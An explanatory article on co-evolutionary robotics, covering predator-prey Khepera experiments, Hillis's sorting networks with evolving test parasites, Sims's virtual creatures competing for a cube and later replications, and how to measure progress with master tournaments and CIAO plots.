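# Co-evolution of robots with each other and with their environments

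## How robots are evolved, and what changes when their surroundings evolve too

Evolutionary robotics breeds robot controllers, and sometimes robot bodies, through repeated selection and mutation. A controller is the program that turns a robot's sensor readings into movements. In most of this work it is a small neural network, a set of simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength. A computer sets those strengths at random at first, tests the resulting robots, and builds the next generation from slightly altered copies of the ones that scored best. *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection* (Floreano and Keller, 2010) traces the idea to Alan Turing in the 1950s and dates the first experiments with autonomous robots to the early 1990s.

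The main argument for evolving robots is that their behaviour is hard to design directly. Nolfi and Floreano (2000) point out in *Evolutionary Robotics* that behaviour results from the interaction between the robot and its environment. Every movement changes what the sensors pick up next, so a designer cannot predict the behaviour from the program alone.

Co-evolution is any evolution in which each agent's fitness depends on other things that are also evolving. Fitness is the score, or the actual reproductive success, that determines which agents leave offspring.

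### One generation, step by step

Floreano and Keller describe a simple case without co-evolution. A small two-wheeled robot drives around a looping maze. It has eight distance sensors, six on one side of its round body and two on the other, and the aim is to evolve driving without collisions. One generation runs like this:

1. The computer reads a robot's genome, a string of bits, and translates it into the strengths of the connections between the eight sensor units and two motor units, one for each wheel. In the first generation the bits are random.
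2. The robot drives in the maze with that controller, on its own, for one trial.
3. A formula turns the trial into a single number, the robot's fitness. Here the number reflects how efficiently the robot moved through the maze.
4. Once every robot has had its trial, the computer keeps the genomes with the highest fitness and discards the rest.
5. The computer copies the surviving genomes with random errors, and the copies form the next generation.

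Nolfi and Floreano (1998), in *Co-evolving predator and prey robots*, give exact figures for the last two steps from a different experiment. Their predator genome encoded 32 numbers at eight bits each, or 256 bits. The best 20 of 100 robots each left five offspring, which restored the population to 100. Each bit mutated with probability 0.02, so a typical offspring had about five mutations. Many experiments also combine the genomes of two parents, but Nolfi and Floreano left this out because it had made no visible difference in their earlier runs.

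In the maze, three separate populations of 80 robots each went through this loop, and in under 100 generations most of the robots drove without hitting anything. The fitness formula did not specify a direction of travel, yet the best robots in all three populations drove with the six-sensor side in front, because robots that went the other way hit corners more often and left fewer offspring. The best robots also settled at about half their maximum speed. When the experimenters forced them to go faster, they collided more often because their sensors refreshed only every 300 milliseconds, too slowly to detect a wall in time. Even here, the behaviour that earned a high score depended on the sensors, the wheels and the maze, as well as on the formula the experimenters chose.

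The maze itself never changed, though. A given score in generation 90 meant the same as it had in generation 10.

### Opponents, partners and terrain

A robot's surroundings can adapt in three main ways. In the best-studied case, they contain opponents that also evolve. A population of predator robots evolves to catch prey robots, which evolve to escape, and each capture raises the predator's fitness score and lowers the prey's.

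Partners also evolve, but their interests partly overlap. Floreano and Keller describe groups of ten robots that pushed tokens towards a wall. A large token took at least two robots to move and earned a point for every member of the group, so a robot's fitness depended on how well its partners pushed. When the arena held only large tokens, cooperation evolved in all 20 runs. But a small token earned a point only for the robot that pushed it, and when small tokens were also available, groups of unrelated robots specialised in pushing those.

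Terrain can evolve if it has a genome, such as a list of step heights and gap widths that mutates from one generation to the next. A predator's fitness can be measured by how well it catches prey, but an obstacle course has no such obvious measure, so the experimenter has to decide which courses reproduce. Scoring courses by how many robots fail them would work poorly, because an impassable wall would get the highest score. One later solution replaces ranking with a minimal criterion, a threshold that an agent or environment must pass to reproduce.

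None of this applies to a maze that is reshuffled at random every generation, because the changes don't depend on what the robots have become good at.

### Hillis's sorting networks

An early and influential demonstration of evolving surroundings did not involve robots. In *Co-Evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure*, Hillis (1990) set out to evolve sorting networks. A sorting network is a fixed sequence of steps, each of which compares the numbers at two set positions in a list and swaps them if they are in the wrong order. Networks with fewer steps are better. For lists of 16 numbers, human designers had reduced the number of steps from 65 in 1962 to 60 in 1969, which was still the record when Hillis wrote.

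Hillis first used ordinary evolution on a population of 65,536 networks for up to 5,000 generations, scoring each network by the share of sample lists it sorted correctly. The best network needed 65 steps. Two problems limited progress. Populations settled on a local optimum, a decent design that no small change could improve. Also, after a few generations almost every network passed almost every test, so the tests no longer separated good networks from slightly better ones.

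Hillis then let the tests evolve too. A second population of "parasites" lived on the same grid as the networks. Each parasite was a set of 10 to 20 lists, and its fitness was the number of those lists that the network at its grid position failed to sort. When a flawed design spread widely, lists that exposed its flaw multiplied because they now defeated many networks. Runs with fixed tests had tended to stall after a few hundred generations, but Hillis saw no such tendency with parasites even after tens of thousands. The best network from the runs with parasites needed 61 steps.

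That is one step longer than the human record, and Hillis gave the populations a head start by seeding them with the 32 opening steps that most good networks share. He also reports only the best network from each method, without saying how many runs he made, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. Sorting suits co-evolution well because every list can be sorted, so the tests could never become impossible. Networks can also be checked independently of the evolving tests, since one that sorts all 65,536 possible lists of 16 zeros and ones will sort any list of 16 items.

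### Why the scores stop measuring progress

Robots that chase each other have no such yardstick. At the end of the 1990s, Floreano, Nolfi and Mondada, in *Co-Evolution and Ontogenetic Change in Competing Robots*, ran a predator and a prey on physical robots and scored both by time. A trial ended when the robots touched or after 500 control cycles. If it lasted *x* cycles, the prey scored *x*/500 and the predator 1 − *x*/500, and the computer averaged each robot's scores over several trials. The two scores in a trial always add up to 1, so they cannot both rise, however skilled the robots become.

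In a made-up example, a predator has skill *p*, its prey has skill *q*, and the chance of a capture is *p*/(*p* + *q*). Both skills rise from 1 in generation 10 to 9 in generation 50, but the chance of a capture is 1/2 in both generations.

| Chance of capture | Prey of generation 10 | Prey of generation 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Predator of generation 10 | 50% | 10% |
| Predator of generation 50 | 90% | 50% |

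During the run, predators only meet prey from their own generation. The experimenter therefore records a predators' score of 50% in both generation 10 and generation 50, although both sides have become nine times as skilled. The score would also stay at 50% if neither population had improved. A rising score is ambiguous too, because the predators' score would climb from 50% to 90% if their skill rose from 1 to 9 while the prey's stayed at 1, or if the prey's skill fell from 1 to 1/9 while the predators' stayed at 1. Simione and Nolfi (2019), in *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution*, warn about both ambiguities in real experiments.

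In the Red Queen effect, opponents improve together, so their scores against each other show no progress. The biologist Leigh Van Valen took the name in 1973 from the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run to stay where she is. Biologists use it for a claim about survival. *Digital Red Queen* (2026), a study of competing computer programs, restates that claim as a need to keep evolving just to maintain relative fitness.

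One remedy is to save old robots and run the matches that never took place, which are the off-diagonal cells of the table. Nolfi and Floreano's version, the master tournament, pits the best robot of each generation against the best opponents of every generation, both earlier and later.

### Why co-evolution might help, and the bootstrap problem

Given this trouble with measurement, why co-evolve anything? Nolfi and Floreano gave three reasons in 1998.

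In co-evolution, the challenge grows as the agents improve. Early predators face clumsy prey, and the prey get better only as they evolve too, so nobody has to design a series of increasingly difficult tasks. *Co-Evolving Complexity* (2025) offers recent support from a neighbouring field. Its simulated attackers and defenders improved by reinforcement learning, which uses trial, error and reward. When one side stopped adapting, the other side's strategies soon stopped developing too.

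Variety among the prey also helps. A random controller has almost no chance of catching one excellent prey, but it is much more likely to catch at least one in a mixed group. Selection can then favor it over controllers that catch none.

The remaining reason is that co-evolution can help populations escape local optima. When opponents change, a design that used to beat all its near variants may stop doing so, and the population moves away from it, as Hillis's networks did. The new designs aren't necessarily better, though. *Governing Strategic Dynamics* (2025) calls the Red Queen effect double-edged because the constant pressure can either preserve diversity or trap populations in unproductive cycles.

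Growing challenges and varied opponents are both relevant to what Nolfi and Floreano call the bootstrap problem. If the task is hard, every robot in the first generations scores zero, so selection cannot tell them apart and cannot start. One remedy is incremental evolution, in which the experimenter starts with an easy version of the task and makes it harder in stages. This requires more supervision, and the chosen stages may push evolution in an unhelpful direction. Co-evolution could produce the stages without the experimenter having to design them.

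Nolfi and Floreano tested that promise by co-evolving predators and prey that carried small lamps and sensed each other's light, in an arena with 13 cylindrical obstacles. They then took the best prey from each of ten runs, stopped its evolution, and evolved new predators against it from scratch for 100 generations. In eight of the ten runs, even the best new predators caught the prey less than 15% of the time. Early predators had caught it only occasionally, by luck, and their offspring usually could not repeat the catch. By comparison, the best co-evolved predators caught the best co-evolved prey at least 25% of the time in nine out of ten runs.

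This result supports co-evolution, but the evidence is narrow. A gap between 15% and 25% is modest, and it appeared only for predators in this one setup. In the same arena, ordinary evolution easily produced prey that escaped the best co-evolved predators. In three easier setups, it produced near-perfect opponents for the co-evolved champions of either side. Co-evolution seems to have an advantage when a task is too hard for any random controller to make initial progress, and Nolfi and Floreano had to complicate their robots' world before they found such a task.

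### Four ways an arms race can end

An arms race is a series of generations in which opponents drive each other to better strategies. In *Arms races between and within species* (1979), the biologists Richard Dawkins and John Krebs set out four ways an arms race can end.

- One side drives the other to extinction.
- One side reaches its optimum and thereby keeps the other from reaching its own.
- Both sides reach a mutual local optimum, where neither gains from a small change. Their example is flowers and bees.
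- The race has no stable end and cycles indefinitely.

Which side gets ahead depends partly on how much each has to lose. Selection acts more strongly on rabbits than on foxes, because a rabbit that loses the chase dies, while a fox that loses it only misses a meal. Dawkins and Krebs call this the life-dinner principle.

In most robot experiments, populations cannot go extinct because the computer refills each one to a fixed size. The nearest equivalent is a contest so one-sided that every member of the losing population scores zero. There is then no basis for selecting one member over another, and the bootstrap problem returns mid-run.

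Early experiments with competing robots produced cycling, in which robots repeatedly lose and rediscover the same strategies as their opponents change. Nolfi and Pagliuca (2025), in *Global progress in competitive co-evolution*, report that the robots in these experiments consistently improved at first, then switched between strategies that each worked against the current opponent but did worse against others. Nolfi and Floreano's predators, for instance, alternated between chasing their prey and lying in wait for it. The skill numbers in the table above cannot represent cycling because they are based on the assumption that a robot that beats a strong opponent also beats every weaker one, which may not be true in a chase.

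### Local, historical and global progress

A population can keep winning without improving overall. In *Why Coevolution Doesn't "Work"*, Miconi (2009) attributes much of the confusion in the field to using "progress" for three different things. Local progress is improvement against current opponents, historical progress is improvement against past opponents, and global progress is improvement against all possible opponents.

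Agents can make local progress, meaning they do better against their current opponents, without improving overall. In rock, paper, scissors, a player who always switches to whatever beats the opponent's present habit makes local progress but never gets better at the game. Historical progress, which means doing better against past opponents too, is a stricter standard. Experimenters can select for it directly by keeping a hall of fame, an archive of past champions that serve as test opponents. However, agents can become fitted to the archive and remain weak against all other opponents.

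Most experimenters want global progress, but nobody can measure it exactly because there are too many possible opponents to test. The prey genome in the 1998 experiments, for example, had 176 bits, which allows 2<sup>176</sup> different prey. Nolfi and Pagliuca estimate global progress by testing agents against opponents they have never met, taken from separate evolutionary runs. Testing against opponents from later generations of the same run gives a further indication.

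### The question of control

In a co-evolutionary run, the experimenter still chooses the robots' bodies and sensors, the arena, who meets whom, what counts as a win, and how many of the winners breed. But what a predator must do to catch the prey in generation 50 depends on the prey of that generation, which no one designed. *Competitive Co-Evolutionary Robotics* (1998) presented this as the attraction of the method, a route to machines "capable of setting their own goals". The goal itself stayed in the experimenters' fitness formula, and the robots changed what their opponents had to do to achieve it. But the same paper also concluded that co-evolution does not optimise the objective criteria that people would intuitively expect. This raises the question of how far experimenters can determine what the robots come to do by controlling only the rules of selection.

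## Simulated creatures that compete for a cube

Experimenters built the bodies of the wheeled robots described so far, and selection shaped only the controllers. In *Evolved Virtual Creatures*, Karl Sims (1994) let selection shape both body and controller. His creatures were assemblies of rigid blocks in a three-dimensional physics simulation. He bred some to swim, walk or jump, and others to compete for control of a green cube. A swimmer's score depended only on how it moved through the simulated water, but a competitor's score also depended on its opponent, which was evolving too.

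### A genome that grows a body and its nerves

Each creature's genome was a directed graph, a set of nodes joined by one-way links. Each node held the instructions for one block: its dimensions, the type of joint that attached it to its parent block, and how far that joint could bend. Each link set the position, angle and scale of the next block relative to its parent, and could also mirror the block. To grow a creature, the program started at a root node and followed the links, adding a block each time it reached a node.

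Links could lead back to the same node, so a small genome could describe a large body. For example, a hypothetical genome might have two nodes, "trunk" and "leg". The trunk node links to itself, with a limit of three repetitions, and has two links to the leg node, one of them mirrored. The program grows a chain of three trunk blocks with a pair of legs on each, making nine blocks from two nodes. A single mutation that lengthens the leg node lengthens all six legs.

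The nervous system grew along with the body because each body node contained a smaller graph of sensors, neurons and effectors (outputs that apply force at a joint). When the program made six copies of a leg, each copy included the leg's circuit. Circuits in adjacent blocks could exchange signals, and a separate set of central neurons could coordinate the whole body. Each neuron computed one of 23 functions, including sums, comparisons and oscillators. Having oscillators built in makes rhythmic movement much easier to evolve.

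The creatures had sensors for the angles of their joints and for contact on each face of each block. They could also have light sensors. Sims placed a light in the cube and a light of another colour at the opponent's centre of mass, and each light sensor gave the direction of one of these lights, even when something blocked it. Evolution could therefore connect a creature's movements to the position of the cube, the opponent, both or neither.

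Sims made each joint's maximum strength proportional to the cross-sectional area of the blocks it joined. A creature twice as large in every dimension was four times as strong but eight times as heavy, so being bigger was not automatically an advantage.

### Eight seconds to win the cube

Two creatures started on opposite sides of the cube, and the match lasted eight seconds of simulated time. The program then measured the distance from the centre of the cube to the nearest point on each creature's body. If those distances are *d*<sub>1</sub> and *d*<sub>2</sub>, the fitness scores are:

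*f*<sub>1</sub> = 1 + (*d*<sub>2</sub> − *d*<sub>1</sub>) / (*d*<sub>1</sub> + *d*<sub>2</sub>)

*f*<sub>2</sub> = 1 + (*d*<sub>1</sub> − *d*<sub>2</sub>) / (*d*<sub>1</sub> + *d*<sub>2</sub>)

If creature 1 finishes 1 unit from the cube and creature 2 finishes 3 units away, creature 1 scores 1 + 2/4 = 1.5 and creature 2 scores 0.5. If creature 1 also pushes its opponent back to a distance of 7, it scores 1 + 6/8 = 1.75 without getting closer itself. The formula therefore rewards keeping the opponent away as well as reaching the cube. If both creatures were touching the cube, the program favoured the one that surrounded it more.

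The two scores always add up to 2. Like the scores of predator and prey robots, they cannot show whether both sides have improved.

Under this formula, a tall creature could win by toppling onto the cube, without evolving any real movement. Sims called this strategy "inelegant" and set the starting rules to discourage it. Each creature had to start behind a sloping plane that leaned away from the cube, so taller creatures started further back. For example, suppose the plane meets the ground 2 units from the cube and rises at 45 degrees. A pole 1 unit tall has to stand 3 units from the cube, and a pole 5 units tall has to stand 7 units away. If both fall forward, their tips land 2 units from the cube, so the taller pole gets no closer. Before the match, Sims also let gravity act on each body until it came to rest, so that a creature could not gain an advantage by starting in a raised posture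 and collapsing.

The rules reduced the advantage of falling, but some creatures still evolved to fall forward, reach out and land on top of the cube. Sims also released outtakes of creatures that cheated in other unexpected ways.

### Who plays whom

The simulated matches took up most of the computing time, so the choice of pairings mattered. The table below compares the main ways to pair creatures within a single population of *N*. The last column uses Sims's typical population of 300.

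| Pairing | Matches per generation | With *N* = 300 |
|---|---|---|
| All against all | (*N*² − *N*)/2 | 44,850 |
| Random pairs | *N*/2 | 150 |
| Knockout tournament | *N* − 1 | 299 |
| All against the previous best | *N* − 1 | 299 |

At eight seconds a match, pitting every creature against every other would take about 100 hours of simulated time per generation, compared with 40 minutes if each creature faces only the previous generation's top scorer. Pairing creatures at random takes even less time, but a mediocre creature can get a high score by drawing a very weak opponent. The early rounds of a knockout tournament depend on luck in the same way. Facing the same top scorer makes the creatures' scores directly comparable, and that opponent is known to be competent.

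Sims tried several of these schemes and preferred the one in which every creature competed against the best of the previous generation. He also preferred using two species, with creatures breeding only within their own species and competing only against the other. He had no overall measure of success, so he made both choices subjectively, picking the settings whose results looked most "interesting". This was reasonable for an exploratory project, but it doesn't show that the scheme breeds stronger creatures. Sims also noticed a weakness in the scheme, which was that the best creature's strategy could change suddenly from one generation to the next, so that the whole opposing species had to compete against a different strategy.

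After the matches, the top fifth of the population survived and left offspring in proportion to their scores. About 40% of the offspring were altered copies of one parent. The rest combined two parents, either by splicing their lists of nodes or by grafting part of one graph onto the other. A run of 100 generations took about four hours on a parallel computer with 32 processors.

### Strategies and counter-strategies

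Some species took many generations to reach the cube at all, while others found a fairly good method within 10 or 20. In one run, one species succeeded early and the other never evolved an effective counterstrategy. In other runs, the lead switched between the two species many times.

The creatures reached the cube by unfolding an arm onto it, crawling like an inchworm, rolling, or in a few cases walking on something like legs. Once both species could reach it, some creatures pushed the opponent away. Others knocked the cube aside and followed it, or covered it so that the opponent could not get close. Some of these counter-strategies exploited one weakness, and a small change to the original strategy defeated them within a few generations. Others beat the original strategy permanently, and the losing species had to evolve a new one to regain the lead.

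Sims collected the best creatures from many runs and played them against each other. The overall winner very quickly batted the cube sideways with one arm and caught it with the other. It narrowly beat a creature with a single long arm that pushed the cube aside and then used its light sensors to follow it. A larger creature could walk away with the cube and beat some opponents by a wide margin, but it was slow to reach the cube and tended to lose to faster ones. A crab-like creature walked well but continued blindly past the cube and over its opponent.

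Most of the creatures, like the crab and unlike the tracking arm, moved in much the same way whatever the opponent did. They adapted mostly over generations rather than during a match. Sims suggested that a creature gains little from being adaptable when it has only one opposing species to beat, and that evolving many species together might reward adaptability more.

These results showed that competition could produce a wide variety of bodies and tactics that nobody had designed. They are much weaker evidence of an arms race with lasting progress. Sims described selected examples and did not report how often each strategy evolved, or whether the late champions of a run could beat the early ones. He hoped that competition would produce more complex creatures than selection for a fixed goal, but he did not compare the two.

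### Rebuilding the experiment

Few researchers followed up Sims's work at first. Taylor and Massey (2001), in *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies and Controllers*, suggest this was because it needed a great deal of computing power and because an accurate and fast physics simulation was hard to write. By 1999 both problems had eased, and they rebuilt Sims's system on ordinary PCs with a commercial physics engine. A run of 50 to 100 generations with 300 creatures took four to eight hours on one machine.

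They kept the graph genome but changed some of the mechanics. Sims's effectors applied forces directly, whereas theirs set a target angle for the joint and pushed the limb towards it. This change made useful movements evolve much faster. The system produced snake-like swimmers, corkscrew swimmers, and crawlers that pushed themselves along with limbs.

Even "move forward" was hard to specify as a goal. When Taylor and Massey scored swimmers by distance travelled, many populations settled on a creature that gave one strong push and then drifted to a halt. Other creatures started folded up and then unfolded, which shifted their centre of mass and counted as travel. Taylor and Massey could block each trick with a more detailed formula, but they had wanted to specify behaviour only in general terms. They also had to discard creatures whose violent movements made the physics engine fail and their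 body parts fly apart.

In Taylor and Massey's system, though, every creature swam or crawled alone, without competing, and they left co-evolution for future work. The other recent projects they surveyed had no contests either. In one of these, Hod Lipson and Jordan Pollack extended Sims's work by evolving crawlers in simulation and then making them with a 3D printer. The physical robots moved in broadly the same way as the simulated ones.

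In *A virtual creatures model for studies in artificial evolution*, from the mid-2000s, Miconi and Channon judged Taylor and Massey's creatures inferior to Sims's, though they admitted that comparing creatures by eye is partly subjective. They also complained that Sims had left crucial details out of his description of his system. Their version replaced his 23 kinds of neuron with standard ones, so evolution had to assemble any rhythm from several simple units. It still produced creatures they considered comparable to his.

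Miconi and Channon used that system to compare ways of pairing opponents in *The N-Strikes-Out Algorithm*. They re-ran the cube contest with two species of 100 creatures each, using Sims's scheme, in which every creature faces the other species' previous best, and their own, which eliminates a creature after its second defeat. Each scheme ran for 150,000 matches. In their first version, Sims's scheme did badly. Both species would reach a decent standard, and then a crude creature would appear that happened to exploit a weakness in the other species' champion. It would become its own species' champion, however badly it did against everyone else, and both species more or less had to start again.

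One common weakness was called "sensor hijacking". A creature might walk well only if its sensors detected the opponent within a certain distance. An opponent could then win by lying still or falling on its side, which left the walker without the signal it depended on.

Miconi and Channon then cut the share of survivors from 50% to the 20% Sims had used, and removed some of the sensors. Sims's scheme improved enormously and now found good designs faster than theirs, although the two performed similarly by the end. The performance of its champions still varied more erratically when the experimenters matched them against opponents from other points in the same run. The scheme Sims chose by eye was a good one, but its success depended on details that have little to do with how opponents are paired.

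The replication also helped explain why one species could fall far behind without selection stopping altogether. If the opposing champion always finishes 1 unit from the cube, a creature that finishes 4 units away scores 0.4, and one that finishes 9 units away scores 0.2. Both lose, but selection can still favour the first, because the score is graded and creatures compete for survival only with members of their own species, which all face the same champion. If only wins counted, both would score zero, and the bootstrap problem would return. Graded scoring does not guarantee that the losing species recovers, and in one of Sims's runs the second species never caught up.

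### Bodies that evolve to fight

Competitive experiments with evolving bodies remained rare. *In Silicon No One Can Hear You Scream* (2008) describes virtual creatures that evolved to strike each other, where damage depended on how much each limb contributed to a collision. *The body is not a given* (2019) combined evolution with reinforcement learning in a contest similar to sumo wrestling.

Evolving a body together with its controller is difficult even without an opponent. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Embodied Co-Design for Rapidly Evolving Agents* that even a small change to the body can make a learned controller useless. A fair test of a new body therefore usually requires training a new controller from scratch. Otherwise, selection may reject a promising body because its inherited controller handles it badly. *Evolutionary Brain-Body Co-Optimization Consistently Fails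 to Select for Morphological Potential* (2025) found that, in soft simulated robots that only had to travel, evolving body and brain together consistently failed to select bodies for their potential.

*CompetEvo* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) makes the problem easier by fixing the number of limbs. Its three bodies are an ant with four legs, a bug with six and a spider with eight. Five numbers set the dimensions of each leg, so the three designs have 20, 30 and 40 adjustable numbers. CompetEvo trains each agent by reinforcement learning rather than breeding a population. The agent is a neural network with two parts, which are trained together. One part sets the leg dimensions before the match. The other controls the movements and receives those dimensions as an input, so it can adjust to a changed body. The agents train by self-play, against earlier versions of their opponents.

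There were two contests. In run-to-goal, each agent tried to reach a line behind its opponent, for a reward of 1,000 points if it won and a penalty of 1,000 if it lost. In sumo, it had to push the opponent out of the ring or knock it flat, for plus or minus 2,000, and a draw cost both sides 1,000. Beginners almost never win by skill, so Huang and colleagues first trained the agents to walk and then mixed two kinds of reward:

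*R* = *κR*<sub>d</sub> + (1 − *κ*)*R*<sub>s</sub>, where *κ* = max((*T* − *t*)/*T*, 0)

Here *R*<sub>d</sub> is a frequent reward for basic skills such as moving towards the goal, *R*<sub>s</sub> is the reward for the result, *t* is the current round of training, and *T* was 1,000. The weight of *R*<sub>d</sub> was 75% at round 250 and 25% at round 750. Sumo training lasted up to 2,000 rounds, so only the result counted in the second half.

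Huang and colleagues ran 100 matches for each pairing of agents. Agents with adjustable bodies won much more often than they lost against the original version of the same animal, for all three animals in both contests. They also did better than the originals against most other species. The spider was poor at sumo with either body, because its many thin legs were hard to coordinate and easy to unbalance. The only outright failure was the adjustable bug against the ordinary ant in run-to-goal, where the small ant got underneath the bug, lifted it off the ground and carried it to the goal.

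The agents with new bodies also used new tactics. In run-to-goal, agents grew heavy front legs and used their momentum to throw themselves forward. One bug grew three very strong legs, clamped them around an opponent's leg and flipped the opponent over. Some spiders grew two or three long legs that formed a tripod with the shorter ones.

Greater strength may partly explain these wins. In CompetEvo, a thicker limb also gets a stronger joint, so an adjustable agent could gain strength that its fixed opponent could not, and in sumo most of the leg dimensions grew. Huang and colleagues did not test bodies that had adapted to a task without an opponent, so their results show that an adjustable body helps in a fight, but not that competition is a better way to design a body.

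Anne, Syrkis and colleagues (2025) came closer to that comparison in *Adversarial Coevolutionary Illumination with Generational Adversarial MAP-Elites*. They cite Sims's cube contest as a forerunner, and one of their tasks closely resembles it. Two soft robots start at opposite edges of a flat arena, and a robot's fitness is the share of 200 time steps in which it is closer to the centre than its opponent. Each robot is a grid of up to 25 squares, some rigid, some soft, and some that expand and contract in a fixed rhythm. It has no sensors or controller, so only the body evolves.

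Anne and colleagues' algorithm evolves one side against 50 fixed opponents, picks 50 varied and successful robots from the result, and then evolves the other side against those. It keeps the collection diverse by using an image-recognition model to compare videos of the matches. As a control, they gave each side the same total number of trials against a fixed set of random opponents. They ran each method three times and entered the ten best bodies per side from each run in a tournament. The co-evolved bodies were clearly stronger. They were also faster, because under this scoring a robot that already beats a slow opponent to the centre gains little from more speed.

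However, the control was weak because random robots are poor opponents. A fixed set of good opponents might have worked as well as co-evolving ones, as fixed champions did in most of Nolfi and Floreano's setups.

The soft robots also stopped evolving new kinds of body almost at once. Anne and colleagues sorted the bodies from one run into five types and found all five in the first generation. Most of the types became better at wrestling in later generations. The researchers attribute the lack of new types partly to the small space of possible bodies, and they propose evolving controllers together with the bodies next, as Sims did in 1994.

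## Predator and prey robots that cycle through strategies

Sims did not report whether the late champions of a run could beat the early ones. In 1995 Dave Cliff and Geoffrey Miller proposed a way to test this while they were evolving simulated pursuers and evaders on a flat surface. Small neural networks controlled the agents, and the agents' eyes evolved along with the networks. Pursuers usually evolved eyes at the front, like cheetahs, and evaders evolved eyes that pointed sideways or backwards, like gazelles.

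Cliff and Miller saved the best agent of every generation. After the run, they played each one against the best opponents of its own generation and of all earlier ones. The results fill a triangular grid with one shaded square per match, called a CIAO plot, for "current individual against ancestral opponents". If a population improves steadily, its agents beat older opponents by wider margins, so the shading changes smoothly across the grid. If two populations cycle at a regular pace, the grid has diagonal stripes, because an agent beats opponents from a few generations back, loses to older ones, and beats still older ones.

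Cliff and Miller's agents did not improve steadily. They wrote that good pursuers and evaders evolved, but that both were "rather specially adapted to their opponents' current counter-strategies". In later runs, some agents could beat opponents from much earlier generations, though not every run produced competent agents.

### Two small robots in a white arena

Starting in 1997, Dario Floreano, Stefano Nolfi and Francesco Mondada ran a similar contest with the Khepera, a small, round, two-wheeled laboratory robot. They simulated most runs and used physical robots for a few.

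The predator had a camera with a 36-degree field of view, divided into five sectors, and its controller received a signal showing which sector contained the prey. The prey carried a black stick that stood out against the high white walls of the 47 cm by 47 cm arena. The prey had no camera, but it could drive twice as fast as the predator, at 160 mm per second against 80.

Both robots also had eight infrared sensors, six at the front and two at the back, which could detect a wall about 3 cm away. A robot reflects less infrared light than a white wall, so the prey could detect a predator only when it was about 1 cm away. It could not detect one approaching from its rear left or rear right, where it had no sensors.

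Each robot had a simple controller in which every sensor input fed directly into two motor units, one per wheel. The motor units also fed back into themselves and each other, which gave the robots their only memory. The predator had 13 inputs with two connections each, four feedback connections and two thresholds, for a total of 32 adjustable numbers. The prey had eight inputs, so it had 22 adjustable numbers.

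The settings changed between experiments. The first column of the table gives the settings from Floreano and Nolfi's 1997 paper, *Adaptive Behavior in Competing Co-Evolving Species*, and the last column gives those from their 1998 paper.

| | 1997 simulations | Physical robots | 1998 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots per population | 100 | 20 | 100 |
| Generations | 100 | 25 | 100 |
| Recent generations that supplied opponents | 10 | 5 | 10 |
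| Score | Time until contact | Time until contact | Win or loss |
| Bits per number in the genome | 5 | 5 | 8 |
| Mutation rate per bit | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Separate runs | 6 | 3 | 10 |

Floreano and Keller described the time-scored experiments again in 2010. They wrote that the simulations used 80 robots per population and opponents from five past generations, which does not match the 1997 paper.

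Here each robot faced the champions of several recent generations, rather than a single champion as in Sims's preferred scheme. The researchers hoped this would make co-evolution more stable. The change in scoring also matters, because a prey that survives for 49 of the 50 seconds does almost as well as one that escapes when scores are based on time. Win-or-lose scoring gives it zero, the same as a prey that lasts two seconds.

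The physical runs took about 40 hours each. A workstation handled selection and mutation and sent each new controller by cable to the robot, which ran it on its own processor. The cables passed through rotating contacts on a suspended bar to keep them from tangling. A metal ring around each robot registered contact, and after every trial both robots wandered for five seconds to take up new positions. Floreano and colleagues also had to hang a halogen lamp over the arena because the predator's camera refreshed more slowly in dim light, which the prey had exploited in exploratory runs.

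### From interception to the "spider"

In the time-scored simulations, the two populations' average scores began to swing in opposite directions within 20 generations. Neither side came to dominate, even in runs extended to 500 generations.

Floreano and Keller describe the behaviour behind these swings in one simulated run. The first predators and prey mostly turned on the spot. After a few generations, the prey drove fast around the arena, and the predators tracked them by camera and cut across their paths.

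The predators then became so good at intercepting prey that they lost the ability to avoid walls. They almost always caught the prey before hitting a wall, so avoiding walls hardly increased their number of offspring, and selection no longer preserved the ability.

The prey next evolved to wait for the predator and back away as it approached. This failed when the predator came from a side without sensors. Later prey drove fast again, this time along the walls, and the predators evolved what Floreano and Keller call a "spider" strategy, in which they backed against a wall and waited. The prey sensed them too late to swerve. Finally, the prey evolved to spin on the spot, which made them harder to approach from a blind side, and to reverse away as soon as they sensed a predator.

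The physical robots went through a similar but shorter sequence. At generation 13 the prey drove quickly around the arena, and the predator attacked only when the prey was at a certain distance. By generation 20 the prey was spinning on the spot and dodging. The predator would miss, make a small circle and attack again until it happened to hit one of the prey's blind sides. These predators had also stopped avoiding walls because they no longer needed to. A couple of generations later the prey went back to following the walls quickly, and predators that missed the prey crashed.

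The physical runs lasted twenty-five generations, only enough for one swing in the scores and too few to tell whether the same strategies would keep returning. Every strategy that the physical robots used had also appeared in simulation, so these strategies were not merely products of the simulation. Some simulated strategies did not appear in the physical robots, because sensor noise in the real arena eliminated the more fragile ones. Controllers evolved in simulation also behaved differently when the researchers loaded them into physical robots.

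The predators' habit of waiting is relevant to how much an experimenter should specify in advance. Cliff and Miller's formula rewarded pursuers for getting close to evaders as well as for catching them. Floreano and colleagues could not measure distance on the physical robots, so their formula used only the time until contact. They then repeated the simulations and recorded a distance score without letting it influence selection. The prey generally kept as far from the predator as they could, but the predators did not try to stay close. They tended to wait for the right moment and then attack, and one of them judged the prey's distance from how fast the prey moved across its camera's view. Rewarding closeness would probably have selected against waiting, even though waiting caught prey sooner.

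### Playing champions against the whole run

A CIAO plot covers only past opponents, but Nolfi and Floreano's master tournament also includes future ones. In the 1998 experiments, the best predator of each of the 100 generations played once against the best prey of each generation, for a total of 10,000 matches per run. A predator's score is how many of the 100 prey it catches.

If both sides kept improving, each predator would catch all the prey from earlier generations and lose to all the later ones. A grid of the results would split along its diagonal into a solid block of wins and a solid block of losses. Even in the best of the ten runs, the wins were spread about equally over both halves. In that run, both sides' scores rose for a while, then dropped suddenly. These rises and drops came at different times in different runs, so the average over the ten runs stayed flat.

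The 1997 runs followed the same pattern. In one of them, the best predators from around generation 90 scored fairly well against their contemporaries but could hardly catch the best prey of generations 0 to 10, 35 to 50, or 70 to 80. They had adapted to the ten most recent champions, the only opponents that counted towards their fitness.

These results rule out steady progress but do not prove that the robots were cycling. The plots from the robot experiments have an irregular patchwork of light and dark blocks instead of diagonal stripes. Cartlidge and Bullock (2004), in *Unpicking Tartan CIAO Plots*, found 22 published plots. Ten were patchworks, eight showed progress, four were almost uniform, and none had regular stripes. They then evolved rock, paper, scissors players in three ways to test what a patchwork means.

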